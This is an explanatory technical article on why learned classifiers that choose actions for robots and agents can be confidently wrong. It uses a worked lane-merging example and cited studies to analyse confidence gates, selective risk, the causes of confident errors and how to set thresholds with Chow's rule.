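# Confident Wrong Actions by Learned Classifiers, and the Limits of Confidence and Distance Checks

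## What a confident wrong action is

Many robots, vehicles and software agents choose their next action with a classifier, a program that has learned from examples to sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. Here the classes are the available actions. The classifier scores each one from a description of the situation, and the system carries out the action with the highest score. Sometimes that action is wrong even though its score is very high. Designers often have the system ask a person only when the score is low, so it carries out a high-scoring wrong action without asking.

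*Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2009) describes a machine that learns from a human teacher and asks for help whenever its score is low. The learner still took some wrong actions with high scores, "typically due to over-generalization of the classifier". Over-generalisation means extending an action learned in some situations to others where it is wrong. Some extension is unavoidable because no teacher can show every situation. The simulated highway used to test the method has over 600,000 possible situations, even with distances rounded to whole numbers. Extending a learned action lets a classifier handle new situations correctly, but it can also produce confident mistakes.

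### Policies and demonstrations

A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action. A state is the list of measured features the classifier uses to choose an action, and it may omit facts relevant to the choice. The teacher supplies demonstrations, each of which pairs a recorded state with the action the teacher chose in it. Training fits the classifier to these pairs.

An invented example, small enough to check by hand, shows how this works. A car can join the lane beside it or keep to its own, so its two actions are "merge" and "stay". It measures two features: the length of the gap in the next lane, and the closing speed, which is how fast the car behind that gap is approaching. The teacher gives 31 demonstrations, one for every gap from 5 to 20 m in steps of 0.5 m, and the closing speed is 0 in all of them. The teacher mostly stays when the gap is under 10 m and mostly merges when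 it is longer. Close to 10 m the choices are mixed. Training produces this rule:

p(merge) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8 × (gap − 10)))

At a gap of 10 m, each action has a probability of 0.5, and each additional metre multiplies the odds of merging by about 2.2. The formula does not include closing speed, which never varied in the demonstrations, so training could not estimate its effect.

Working systems have far more features, but many share this structure. OpenVLA is a robot policy that works from a camera image and a written instruction. At each step it makes seven choices, one for each dimension of the robot's action, and each choice picks one numerical bin from a fixed set (Godwin, 2026, *CalVLA*). Software agents can use typed decision models, a term from Brom and Weigang (2026, *Confidence Is Not a Promise*). The calling program sends a state, a question and a list of options in words, and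 gets back a probability for each option. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) announced the general release of one such service in October 2026 and listed choosing an agent's next action among its uses.

None of these classifiers abstains unless someone builds in a way to do so. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that a model returns a prediction for every input, including those where it is likely to be wrong. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) reports that robot policies like OpenVLA output movements even when the instruction is empty or corrupted, because their training paired every input with an action.

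### Confidence, and the gate that uses it

Confidence is the score a classifier gives its chosen action, usually the largest of the predicted probabilities. If p(merge) is 0.98, the car chooses "merge" with confidence 0.98. If p(merge) is 0.1, it chooses "stay" with confidence 0.9.

Products calculate confidence differently, so a threshold copied from one system may not suit another. Jev, a commercial decision model that Brom and Weigang audited, rescales the largest probability so that an even split between the options gives 0. With two options, a largest probability of 0.9 becomes a reported confidence of 0.8. Godwin's robot score averages the top probabilities over the seven choices, so one doubtful choice barely lowers it if the other six are firm.

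According to Brom and Weigang, a confidence of 0.98 describes a group of decisions and doesn't give the probability that any single action is right. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 98 in 100 of the decisions it makes at that confidence are correct, on data like the data used to check its calibration. The probabilities must also add up to 1 over the available actions, so a high figure for "merge" means only that "merge" scored well above "stay". A state unlike anything in the training data can produce that result as easily as an ordinary one.

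A gate is the test that decides, in each state, whether the system acts or asks for help. The invented car's gate lets it act alone when its confidence is at least 0.9. By the formula, the car merges without asking when the gap is at least about 12.75 m, stays without asking when the gap is at most about 7.25 m, and asks for help in between. Chernova and Veloso used a gate of this kind that also required the state to be close enough to some earlier demonstration.

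Asking has drawbacks, and sometimes it is not possible. Chernova and Veloso's learner paused until the teacher answered or the state changed, and they assumed that the task allowed a pause. Their simulator allowed one, but a car at speed needs something safe to do while it waits, such as keeping to its lane in the merging example. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, treat the decision as a comparison between the expected loss from acting and the expected loss from handing over. They tested language models on recorded human decisions in five domains, including driving. The models' implicit thresholds varied widely, and neither architecture nor size predicted them. Someone therefore has to set the threshold deliberately and check it for the model in use.

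### Measuring a gate

Coverage is the share of states in which the gate lets the system act. If the car faces 200 merging decisions and acts alone in 160 of them, coverage is 160 / 200 = 80%.

Selective risk is the error rate among the actions the gate lets through. If 8 of those 160 actions are wrong, selective risk is 8 / 160 = 5%. Each of the 8 is a confident error, a wrong action whose confidence was high enough for the system to act alone. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes such errors as "silent" failures, which is fair because nobody is asked about them. Selective risk is only meaningful alongside the share of actions the gate lets through, because a gate that lets through a single correct action has a selective risk of zero.

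A single error rate can also hide which kind of error is more common. The car loses a few seconds if it wrongly stays, but it may hit someone if it wrongly merges. *Lev-3B* (Betthauser, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a lopsided split for a model that labels computer logs as normal or anomalous. On a logging system kept out of its training, the model confidently missed 2,105 anomalies and confidently raised 84 false alarms. An operator who watched only the alarms would have seen about 4% of the confident errors.

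AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates correct predictions from incorrect ones, without fixing a threshold. *STEP* (2026) defines it as the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Suppose two correct predictions have confidences of 0.95 and 0.80, and two incorrect ones have 0.90 and 0.60. The correct prediction scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 3 / 4 = 0.75. Random confidence scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

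Brom and Weigang measured values from 0.80 to 0.96 for the decision models in their audit. Scores this good are useful for sorting decisions, but even at 0.96 a wrong decision scores higher than a right one in about 4 pairs out of 100, and those wrong decisions may be the ones that clear a high threshold. Robot policies can do much worse. Godwin tested whether OpenVLA's own confidence could be used to distinguish attempts at a task that would succeed from attempts that would fail, and got 0.4485 on a test set of 100 simulated attempts. The confidence was no help, though with so few attempts the shortfall from 0.5 may well be chance. Further training on successes and failures raised the figure to 0.7327 with the same confidence measure, while the success rate fell from 58% to 55%.

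### Three kinds of trouble

A gate can meet three different kinds of difficult state, and confidence deals properly with only one of them.

Ambiguous states lie in a region where similar examples are labeled with different actions. Chernova and Veloso write that this can happen when the teacher is inconsistent, the sensors are noisy, or the teacher can see something the learner cannot. Hendrickx and colleagues add that more data may not help, because the features may not determine the answer. Conflicting examples bring the predicted probabilities of the actions closer together, which lowers confidence.

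State A of the merging example is of this kind. The gap is 10.2 m, the closing speed is 0, and the right action is to stay, because the gap is slightly too short. The formula gives p(merge) = 0.54. Without the gate, the car would wrongly merge, but 0.54 is well below 0.9, so the gate triggers a request to the teacher. The same mechanism can waste the teacher's time. Chernova and Veloso describe a robot with an obstacle straight ahead and free space on both sides. The teacher sometimes goes left and sometimes right, so the robot keeps asking even though either direction would work.

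Unfamiliar states lie far from every training example. Hendrickx and colleagues trace them to gaps in the training set, broken sensors, inputs built to mislead the classifier, and changes in the world since training. In state B the gap is 15 m and the car behind is closing at 6 m/s, so the gap will be gone in two and a half seconds. The right action is to stay. No demonstration included an approaching car, and the formula has no term for closing speed, so it gives p(merge) = 0.982, the same as for a 15 m gap in steady traffic. The gate lets the car merge. The teacher showed that 15 m is enough when nobody is approaching, and the fitted rule over-generalises by treating 15 m as enough at any closing speed.

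In the remaining kind, the state looks familiar but the chosen action is wrong. In state C the gap is again 15 m and the closing speed 0, but a second car, which no sensor records, is entering the gap from the far side. The right action is again to stay, and p(merge) is again 0.982. The recorded state is identical to the one in one of the 31 demonstrations, in which merging was correct. So a test that uses only the recorded features can't stop the dangerous merge without also stopping the safe one.

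Whether a missing feature lowers confidence depends on whether it varied during the demonstrations. Hendrickx and colleagues count missing features among the causes of ambiguity, but state C does not belong in that category because no car entered the gap in any demonstration. The examples therefore agree with one another, and the confidence stays high. If cars had entered the gap in some demonstrations, the teacher would have sometimes stayed and sometimes merged when the gap was about 15 m, and the conflict would have lowered the confidence.

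A plausible action can also be wrong when the state contains all the information the model needs. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used decision models to control a simulated household agent with goals such as "put a heated mug on the side table". They collected 116 states in which the agent stood at the destination with an object it still had to heat, clean or cool. The input included the goal and the full history. On average, Jev assigned 63.8% of its probability to putting the object down at once and 14.6% to actions that led toward the missing step. When the placement was removed from the goal, the share for the missing step rose to 77.6%, so the model could identify that step when there was no easier action toward the goal. A gate at 0.9 would stop an action with a probability of 63.8%, but that figure is an average over many states and doesn't show how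 often the premature action scored above 0.9.

The boundaries between these kinds depend on what the system measures. Without the sensor for closing speed, state B becomes another state C, because the record shows a 15 m gap and nothing unusual. The list of features therefore deserves as much attention as the threshold from anyone who has to approve such a system.

"Stay" is the right action in every row. The gate acts in two of the three test states and is wrong in both, so its coverage is 67% and its selective risk is 100%. The states were chosen to be hard, so these figures don't estimate how the car would do on an ordinary drive.

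| State | Gap | Closing speed | Why "stay" is right | Kind of trouble | Confidence in "merge" | Gate at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.2 m | 0 m/s | The gap is slightly too short | Ambiguous | 0.54 | Asks |
| B | 15 m | 6 m/s | A car is closing from behind | Unfamiliar | 0.982 | Merges |
| C | 15 m | 0 m/s | An unrecorded car is entering the gap | Familiar-looking | 0.982 | Merges |

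## Why a classifier can be certain and wrong in a familiar-looking state

In states B and C of the merging example, the car's classifier assigns a confidence of 0.982 to a merge that would be dangerous. Training did not malfunction, and the rule fits the 31 demonstrations well, but both errors concern something those demonstrations did not settle. Six causes can produce such errors, and depending on the cause, the repair may be more demonstrations, a new sensor, a new action or a second teacher. An engineer therefore needs to identify the cause of a confident error before changing anything.

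### A feature that never varied

The car merges in state B because the fitted rule ignores closing speed. To see how training produces such a rule, give closing speed a weight w of its own:

p(merge) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), with z = 0.8 × (gap − 10) + w × closing speed

Training measures the misfit by a loss. For each demonstration, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the rule gave to the teacher's action, and training adds these up. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the total. For w, that direction comes from the derivative

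dL/dw = Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) × cᵢ

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability of merging in demonstration i, yᵢ is 1 if the teacher merged and 0 if the teacher stayed, and cᵢ is the closing speed. The bracket is the prediction error. Since cᵢ is 0 in all 31 demonstrations, every term in the sum is zero however large the error, so training leaves w at 0 if it starts there.

A weight of −1 would fit the demonstrations equally well, because every closing speed in them is zero, but it would give p(merge) = 0.12 in state B. Two rules with identical training scores therefore give opposite decisions about pulling out in front of a fast car, and which rule training produces depends only on the starting value of w.

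The same thing happens with a feature stuck at a value other than zero. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a linear model trained on squared error, with weights that start at zero. The first gradient on each weight is −2 times the covariance between its feature and the target, so it is zero when the feature is constant.

A single relevant demonstration can make the classifier much less confident. Suppose the teacher stays once in state B. That example contributes (0.982 − 0) × 6 = 5.9 to the derivative, and the other 31 still contribute nothing. One step of size 0.1 on this weight alone changes w to −0.59 and lowers p(merge) in state B to 0.61, low enough for the gate to trigger a query.

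This cause is the easiest to find. An engineer can compare the range of each feature in the demonstrations with its range in use. In the merging car's demonstrations, closing speed is always 0. The engineer can confirm the cause by changing the closing speed in a logged state and checking that the confidence stays at 0.982. However, comparing ranges one feature at a time can miss an absent combination. If the teacher had met approaching cars only at gaps under 8 m, gap and closing speed would both have varied, but the demonstrations would still contain no long gap with a fast car behind it.

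### No room for "none of these"

Classifiers with several actions usually compute a raw score z for each one and convert the scores to probabilities with the softmax formula:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its raw scores. Scores of 14 for "merge" and 10 for "stay" give p(merge) = 0.982, and so do scores of −10 and −14. The loss depends on the same differences, so training does not tie the overall level of the scores to how well any action suits the state. Raw scores therefore do not reliably show when every action is bad.

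Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the merging car's own lane and the gap in the next lane is 5 m. The car should brake, but its only actions are "merge" and "stay". The formula gives "stay" a probability of 0.982, and the car drives into the lorry. A sensor that detected the lorry would not help unless braking were also added to the actions. Chernova and Veloso's simulated car was similarly limited. It drove at a fixed 60 mph among cars doing 20 to 40 mph and could only go forward, left or right, so it would have no correct action if traffic blocked all three.

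Adding a "none of these" option does not solve the problem by itself. If no demonstration has that label, the derivative of the loss with respect to the option's baseline score is the sum of the probabilities the classifier gave it, which is always positive, so each training step lowers the score. To train the option, someone has to collect examples of states in which none of the ordinary actions is right.

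Reviewers who choose from the same list of actions as the classifier can overlook that the right action is missing from it. If they write the right action in their own words instead, an answer such as "brake" reveals the missing action.

### A fact the record leaves out

In state C, the unrecorded car entering the gap makes merging wrong. Call the hidden fact h and the recorded state s. The probability that merging is right, given only the record, is an average over the possible values of h:

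p(merge | s) = Σₕ p(merge | s, h) × p(h | s)

Suppose that in ordinary traffic a hidden car enters 2% of the 15 m gaps with a closing speed of 0. Merging is then right in 98% of these states, so a classifier that reports 0.98 confidence is perfectly calibrated here. Over 1,000 such states, it merges every time and is right 980 times. It is wrong in all 20 cases like C, where a hidden car enters, and its confidence in them is the same as in the safe cases.

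A higher threshold cannot separate the two groups. At 0.99, the car would ask in all 1,000 states, and 49 of every 50 questions would be needless. The average also depends on how often the hidden fact occurred during training. On a road where cars cut into 20% of such gaps, the classifier would still report 0.98 but be right only 80% of the time.

The choice of features can leave out facts that the sensors picked up. Chernova and Veloso's simulator described each state by the lane number and, for each of three lanes, the distance to the nearest car, ahead or behind. If one car was 10 units behind the learner and another was 12 units ahead in the same lane, the state included only the car behind. It also left out the other cars' speeds.

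Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, tested a hidden fact on a real robot that had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. The demonstrations showed two methods, sliding the bin and lifting it into place, with two slides for every lift. For the test, Agia changed the distribution of weight inside the bin, which the robot could not perceive and which made sliding unreliable. The policy slid the bin every time and failed every time. After retraining on a selection of demonstrations with more lifting, it succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials. The new policy knew no more about the weight than the old one; it favoured an action that worked anyway. (The robot generates movements directly and has no confidence score, so the test demonstrates the error without showing how a gate would have rated it.)

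A reviewer can check whether the record of a failed case is missing a fact by choosing an action from the recorded features alone, then choosing again after watching the video. If the answer changes from "merge" to "stay", the video contains information that the record should include.

### A cue that came with the right action

Sometimes the record includes both the real reason for an action and something that merely accompanied it. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a robot must pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl during training. A policy that locates the bowl and reaches beside it succeeds in every demonstration, so the training score cannot show that it has learned the wrong object.

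de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, described a driving version. The camera image includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can learn to predict braking from the light instead of from the pedestrian in the road. On recorded drives it does well, because the light and the braking go together. On the road the light stays off until something brakes, and the network is waiting for the light.

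Their experiments deliberately added such a cue. They used five control tasks: driving a weak car up a hill (MountainCar), making a simulated robot hop, and three Atari games. For each task, they trained two networks of the same design on the same demonstrations. One also received the previous action, drawn as a number on the screen in the games. The other received random noise instead or, in the games, the unaltered screen. All the networks reached almost zero error on demonstrations held out from training. In use, those that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well, or never did. In Pong, the network that received the previous action had lower error on the held-out demonstrations but scored lower in play.

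Suppose a teacher keeps each action for 20 time steps before changing to another. The rule "repeat the last action" is then right in 19 steps out of 20, so a classifier that has learned it can report a confidence of 0.95 and be well calibrated on the recordings. But it is wrong, with the same confidence, whenever the teacher changes action. Once the classifier is in control, the previous action is its own, so it may repeat that action indefinitely.

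De Haan and colleagues also reprint results from a driving study by Wang and colleagues, who trained one policy with the car's past positions and one without. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the held-out actions better.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out data | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
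| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy that looked worse on paper did better on all three driving measures, although the spread in collisions is wide. De Haan and colleagues treat worse performance with more information as the telltale symptom.

Statistics on the recordings are a poor way to find the misleading feature. In MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues measured the mutual information between each feature and the expert's action, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The two real causes scored 0.377 and 0.707 bits. The previous action, which is the misleading feature, scored 0.654, so ranking features by this measure would place it above a real cause. Their remedy was to intervene by running policies that relied on different subsets of the features, then comparing the rewards or asking the expert what to do in states where the policies disagreed.

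Researchers later found the same problem in much larger robot policies. Xing and colleagues created it on a real robot arm by filming all 20 demonstrations of one instruction with a left-hand camera and all 20 of another with a right-hand camera. Both target objects were on the table throughout. When they swapped the cameras, the success rate was 0.2, and the robot often carried out the instruction paired with the camera view in training instead of the one it was given. After they added demonstrations of a third object filmed from both sides, the success rate rose to 0.75, and evaluators who watched the videos no longer saw the robot following the camera view.

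The researchers also calculate how strongly an irrelevant factor, such as the viewpoint, predicts a relevant one, such as the object. If two batches of data share no viewpoints or objects, and the factors vary independently within each batch, the strength on a scale from 0 to 1 is 4 / (D + 4), where D is the total variety within the batches in bits. With one viewpoint and one object per batch, D is 0 and the viewpoint predicts the object perfectly. With two equally common viewpoints and two equally common objects per batch, D is 4 and the strength falls to 0.5. When the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, one policy's success on new combinations dropped to zero.

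An engineer can test for this cause by removing the input that is supposed to determine the action. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) deleted the written instruction from simulated tabletop tasks. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA, still succeeded 69.1% of the time, compared with 97.1% with the instruction. π0.5, another robot policy that takes images and instructions, succeeded 51.7% of the time without the instruction and 96.9% with it. Without the instruction, both fell to about 10% on a group of tasks that share one scene, where only the instruction distinguishes the goals. *LangForce* (2026) compared a policy trained without instructions to one trained with them, and they succeeded in 44.6% and 47.8% of attempts over 24 tasks. A good score with the instruction present is therefore weak evidence that the policy uses it.

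Changing the instruction is a harder test than deleting it. When Fang and colleagues gave π0.5 an instruction for a different, feasible task in a familiar scene, it performed the new task 13.2% of the time and the task it had been trained on in that scene 60.9% of the time. Removing the old task's object from some of these scenes raised the average success rate of three policies from 20% to 40%.

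In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the requested object with another one and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the six policies went almost exclusively to the object's old place. π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts, on a strict count that leaves out closings a shortcut could explain. When the researchers blocked the instruction from the image-processing part of the network, correct reaches fell to 0. When they instead blocked the movement-generating part's direct access to the instruction, correct reaches rose to 64. The network had learned both to find the named object and to go where that object usually stood, and when the two conflicted it usually went to the old place. With the objects in their usual places, 199 of 200 reaches were still correct after direct access was blocked. Ordinary tests could not have exposed the conflict,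 because both behaviors lead to the same spot.

These robot policies mostly generate continuous movements, so the figures show what the policies relied on but not the confidence a gate would have measured. However, if a cue predicts the teacher's action in every training example, a classifier can lower its loss by giving that action a probability close to 1 whenever the cue appears.

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call this family of errors "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". They trained a small network to correct π0.5's movements from examples of an operator taking over. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, π0.5 succeeded 57.5% of the time alone and 95.0% with the corrections. When the small network also received π0.5's proposed movement as an input, success fell to 40.0%, below π0.5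 alone. The network was trained to predict the operator's movement minus the proposed one, so it could learn to subtract the proposal, and then had to learn the whole task from a few takeovers.

Researchers can also trace an error to the training examples behind it. Agia trained a robot to pull a book out horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. Both methods were equally common in the demonstrations, but horizontal pulls more often had a white background. When tested against a white background, the robot succeeded 44% of the time and often pulled horizontally, making the upper book fall. Agia used at most 25 trial runs to estimate how giving each demonstration slightly more weight would change the success rate. Rebalancing the data using these estimates raised the success rate to 84%. A rival method, which trained a classifier to tell failed states from successful ones, appeared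 to single out the stacked book, which was present in the failures but did not cause them.

### An exception too narrow for the data

The merging demonstrations are half a metre apart, so they can't show anything that happens only between two of them. For example, the sensor might miss the low bed of a common type of flatbed trailer and read the space between its cab and its load as a gap of 13.1 to 13.4 m. The teacher demonstrated real gaps of 13.0 and 13.5 m, and mostly merged at such lengths. At 13.25 m the formula therefore gives p(merge) = 0.93, and the car steers into the trailer without asking the teacher.

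One demonstration inside the band would not be enough. The rule has a single slope and a single midpoint, so lowering p(merge) at 13.25 m would also change it at other gaps, where a dozen or so demonstrations of merging keep it high. A more flexible classifier could learn the exception but may not, because doing so would barely improve its accuracy. If an exception covers 1 example in 1,000, getting it wrong every time lowers accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point.

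Guo and colleagues argue that training of this kind rewards the broad pattern of a movement over precision in any one scene. They write that a few examples are enough to send a robot in the right direction, but far more may not make its movements exact. They did not test this explanation separately. The gap between approximate and exact movement does appear in their socket task, where π0.5 inserted a plug in 10% of trials after five hours of demonstrations.

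Chernova and Veloso saw a similar problem in their highway driving task. After their learner had stopped requesting help, it still spent between 1.9% and 3.8% of the time touching another car, depending on how they set the threshold. Most of these collisions happened when it merged slightly too close to another car and clipped its bumper. A correct lane change and an incorrect one differ by only a small distance. The noise they added to the distance readings may also account for some of the collisions.

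Errors of this kind occur in a narrow range of states, with correct decisions on either side. More demonstrations from that range show whether an error is of this kind or comes from a fact missing from the record. If the new demonstrations agree with one another but differ from those in nearby states, the exception is real and the existing features can describe it. If they disagree with one another, the record probably lacks a relevant fact.

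### A wrong label

A classifier can also be wrong because it perfectly reproduces its teacher's mistakes. Random mistakes are less dangerous than consistent ones because they lower the classifier's confidence. If a teacher presses the wrong key in 20% of otherwise identical states, a well-calibrated classifier reports about 0.8 there, and the gate triggers a request for help. A consistent mistake doesn't lower confidence in this way. Suppose the car needs 13.5 m to merge safely, but the teacher believes 10 m is enough. At 13 m the rule gives p(merge) = 0.92, so the car merges without asking.

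Testing on held-out demonstrations does not reveal the mistake, because the same teacher labeled them. The dangerous merge therefore counts as correct in both accuracy and calibration. Chernova and Veloso acknowledge that the teacher's ability limits their policy. One of them did all the teaching, so the labels reflect only one person's judgment.

Labels can also be wrong because of timing. Chernova and Veloso stress that a teacher's answer must be paired with the state the teacher was responding to, since the scene may change between the question and the answer. Their car closes on the others at 20 to 40 mph. At those speeds on a real road, a label recorded half a second late would be paired with a distance that is off by roughly 4.5 to 9 m.

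To find wrong labels, an engineer needs a standard other than the teacher's own labels. A second teacher could relabel some of the demonstrations without seeing the first labels, or the engineer could use a record of near misses that followed actions labeled correct. Demonstrations that are clumsy rather than wrong can still be useful. On a simulated assembly task with demonstrations of mixed quality, Agia found that removing almost any of them made the policy worse.

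### Why extension cannot simply be forbidden

Confining a classifier to states the teacher has shown can rule out most of what it does correctly. On Chernova and Veloso's highway, five training methods used 504 to 1,300 demonstrations, which covered at most about 0.2% of the possible states. Two of the resulting policies drove the test road without a collision after 547 and 703 demonstrations, and nearly everything they did right was in states the teacher had not shown.

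No demonstration included a gap of 14.3 m, but the merging car's rule correctly merges there with a confidence of 0.97. It reaches that answer the same way it reaches its answer in state B, by applying a fitted formula to a new point. The formula works for new gap lengths because a gap between two safe gaps is usually safe, but it fails for new closing speeds because a gap that is safe at one speed may be unsafe at another. The 31 demonstrations do not contain this difference between gap length and closing speed.

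In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues measured how far an extension holds by moving objects various distances and leaving their old places empty. π0.5 reached every object moved by less than 20 cm, 55% of those moved by 20 to 30 cm, and 24% of those moved further.

One error can have several causes, so a positive result for one cause in the table does not rule out the others. Comparing feature ranges is a sensible first check because it needs only the existing data.

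| Cause | What to check | Evidence that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| A feature never varied | Its range in the demonstrations and in use; the effect of changing it alone | It was constant in training, and changing it leaves the confidence the same |
| The right action is not on the list | What reviewers write when they may name any action | They name an action the classifier does not have |
| A relevant fact is missing from the state | Reviewers' answers from the record alone, then with video | They change their answer after seeing the video |
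| The classifier relies on an accompanying cue | The effect of deleting or changing the real reason, and of changing only the cue | The action stays the same without its reason, or changes with the cue |
| An exception is narrower than the data | New demonstrations collected close to the error | They agree with one another and contradict the examples around them |
| The teacher's labels are wrong | A second teacher's labels; outcomes of actions labeled correct | The teachers disagree, or "correct" actions lead to near misses |

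## Setting a confidence threshold and seeing what it misses

The merging car acts without asking for help when its confidence is at least 0.9. A designer can calculate such a threshold from how bad it is to ask for help and how bad it is to act wrongly. The method is called Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who worked on character recognition in the 1950s. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) cites a 1957 paper by Chow for the idea of a classifier that may decline to answer.

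### Deriving the threshold from costs

Call the cost of asking a and the cost of a wrong action e, and count a right action as free. If the chosen action is right with probability p, acting costs (1 − p) × e on average. Asking costs a in every state. Acting is no more expensive than asking when

(1 − p) × e ≤ a, which is the same as p ≥ 1 − a / e

If the penalty is 1 for asking and 10 for an error, the threshold is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. At a confidence of 0.95, the expected penalty for acting is 0.5, half the penalty for asking. At 0.8 it is 2, so the car should ask.

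The threshold depends only on how bad an error is relative to a question, so a reviewer can solve the formula for the ratio that a given threshold implies. A threshold of 0.7 makes sense only if an error is about 3.3 times as bad as a question, a ratio that few operators of a car would accept.

The formula holds only if the teacher is always right. If the teacher is wrong in a fraction r of cases, the expected loss from asking is a + r × e, and the threshold falls to 1 − a / e − r. A teacher who is wrong 5% of the time lowers the car's threshold from 0.9 to 0.85.

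Using a single value of e also means treating all errors as equally bad. Suppose the penalty is 100 for a wrong merge, 2 for a wrong stay and 1 for a question. The same comparison then gives a threshold of 0.99 for merging and 0.5 for staying. The car merges without asking at gaps of about 15.7 m or more, stays without asking at gaps up to 10 m, and asks in between. It asks in 38% of the demonstrated range of 5 to 20 m, hardly more than the 37% with a threshold of 0.9 for both actions, but it now asks at the gaps where it might otherwise merge wrongly.

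Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues, in *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception*, apply this reasoning to a robot that must stop or go. For a self-driving car, missing an object in its path is far worse than stopping for nothing. They point out that with automatic emergency braking, a needless emergency stop is the worse error because the driver is still in charge. They also warn that no weighting of the two errors can make up for misleading probabilities.

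That warning applies to state B, where a car is closing from behind at 6 m/s. The probability that merging is right is zero, but the classifier assigns it 0.982. Chow's rule gives the wrong answer because it uses this incorrect probability as its input.

State C, in which the unrecorded car enters the gap, is different. If that happens in 2% of such gaps, the classifier's confidence of 0.98 is correct. Merging 1,000 times then produces 20 errors and a total penalty of 200, while asking every time produces a penalty of 1,000, so merging is the better choice under the rule. The error penalty of 10 is too low, since a collision is surely worse than ten questions.

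### What a higher threshold does to the merging car

If an error is 100 times as bad as asking a question, the threshold rises to 0.99. States B and C have a confidence of 0.982, so the car now asks in both.

| Threshold | Implied cost of an error, in questions | Stays alone | Merges alone | Asks over this share of the 5–20 m range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | Up to 7.25 m | From 12.75 m | 37% |
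| 0.99 | 100 | Never | From 15.7 m | 72% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | Never | From 18.6 m | 91% |
| 0.9997 | About 3,300 | Never | Never | 100% |

The improvement is narrow. If the gap in both states is 16 m instead of 15 m, the confidence rises to 0.992 and the car merges without asking. The car behind still closes the gap in 2.7 seconds, and the hidden car is still entering from the far side. Confidence depends only on the length of the gap, so raising the threshold only makes the car require a longer gap before it merges without asking. To stop these errors at every gap up to 20 m, the designer would have to raise the threshold until the car never acted without asking in the demonstrated range.

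The extra questions also come in the wrong situations. With a threshold of 0.99, the car asks whether to merge into a 5 m gap because its confidence in staying in its lane is only 0.982. It also asks at every safe 15 m gap.

### Deriving thresholds from past errors

Chernova and Veloso chose their thresholds from the classifier's mistakes instead of from costs. They illustrated three ways a single fixed threshold can fail. In the first example, the demonstrations of two actions did not overlap and the classifier made no errors, but the threshold let it act on only 72% of the points. In the second, the demonstrations overlapped, and the threshold was too low to stop the classifier from acting in the overlap. In the third, the threshold suited one action, whose demonstrations lay close together, but marked 42% of the other action's points as uncertain.

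They therefore gave each decision boundary its own threshold. In their driving system, a boundary belonged to one cluster of similar demonstrations of one action. The procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside some of the demonstrations and train the classifier on the rest.
2. Classify the demonstrations set aside and collect the wrong answers for each boundary.
3. Make the mean confidence of those wrong answers the boundary's threshold, or use 0 if there were none.
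4. In a new state, find the boundary with the highest confidence and act only if that confidence exceeds its threshold.

On the simulated highway, a learner with these thresholds stopped asking for demonstrations after 504 and then spent 1.9% of the time touching another car. With the best single threshold found by hand, it needed 1,008 demonstrations and spent 3.8% of the time touching another car. The number of clusters varied between 9 and 41 during training, so nobody could have tuned each threshold by hand. Halving the number of demonstrations without adding collisions is a substantial gain, although the comparison used one teacher and one stretch of test road.

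The third step is weak because a mean generally lies below some of the values it summarises, so some errors already observed would pass. Suppose the merging car wrongly chose "merge" in four of the demonstrations set aside, with confidences of 0.55, 0.60, 0.72 and 0.93. The mean is 0.70, so the last two errors would pass. A fifth error at 0.52 would lower the mean to 0.66, so finding another mistake would make the car less cautious.

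Chernova and Veloso chose the mean so that a few noisy points would not determine the threshold. They suggest the maximum, or a value based on the standard deviation, for a more cautious threshold. The maximum would be 0.93 here and would stop all five errors, but one mislabeled demonstration could then raise the threshold close to 1.

A threshold of 0 also needs care, since it lets the system act at any confidence. A classifier that is wrong a quarter of the time still has about a 6% chance of making no errors on 10 held-out demonstrations. No version of the procedure can account for errors that do not occur on the demonstrations. For example, none of the merging car's demonstrations includes an approaching car, so state B cannot influence the threshold.

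These thresholds may not be probabilities either. When Chernova and Veloso trained four kinds of classifier on the same points, the thresholds included 0.012, 0.825 and 335.33. Scores like the last one must be converted to probabilities before Chow's rule can be applied.

### Calibration and ranking

Calibration performs that conversion. The expected calibration error is the usual measure of how far a classifier's confidence departs from its accuracy. To compute it, an engineer groups the decisions by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

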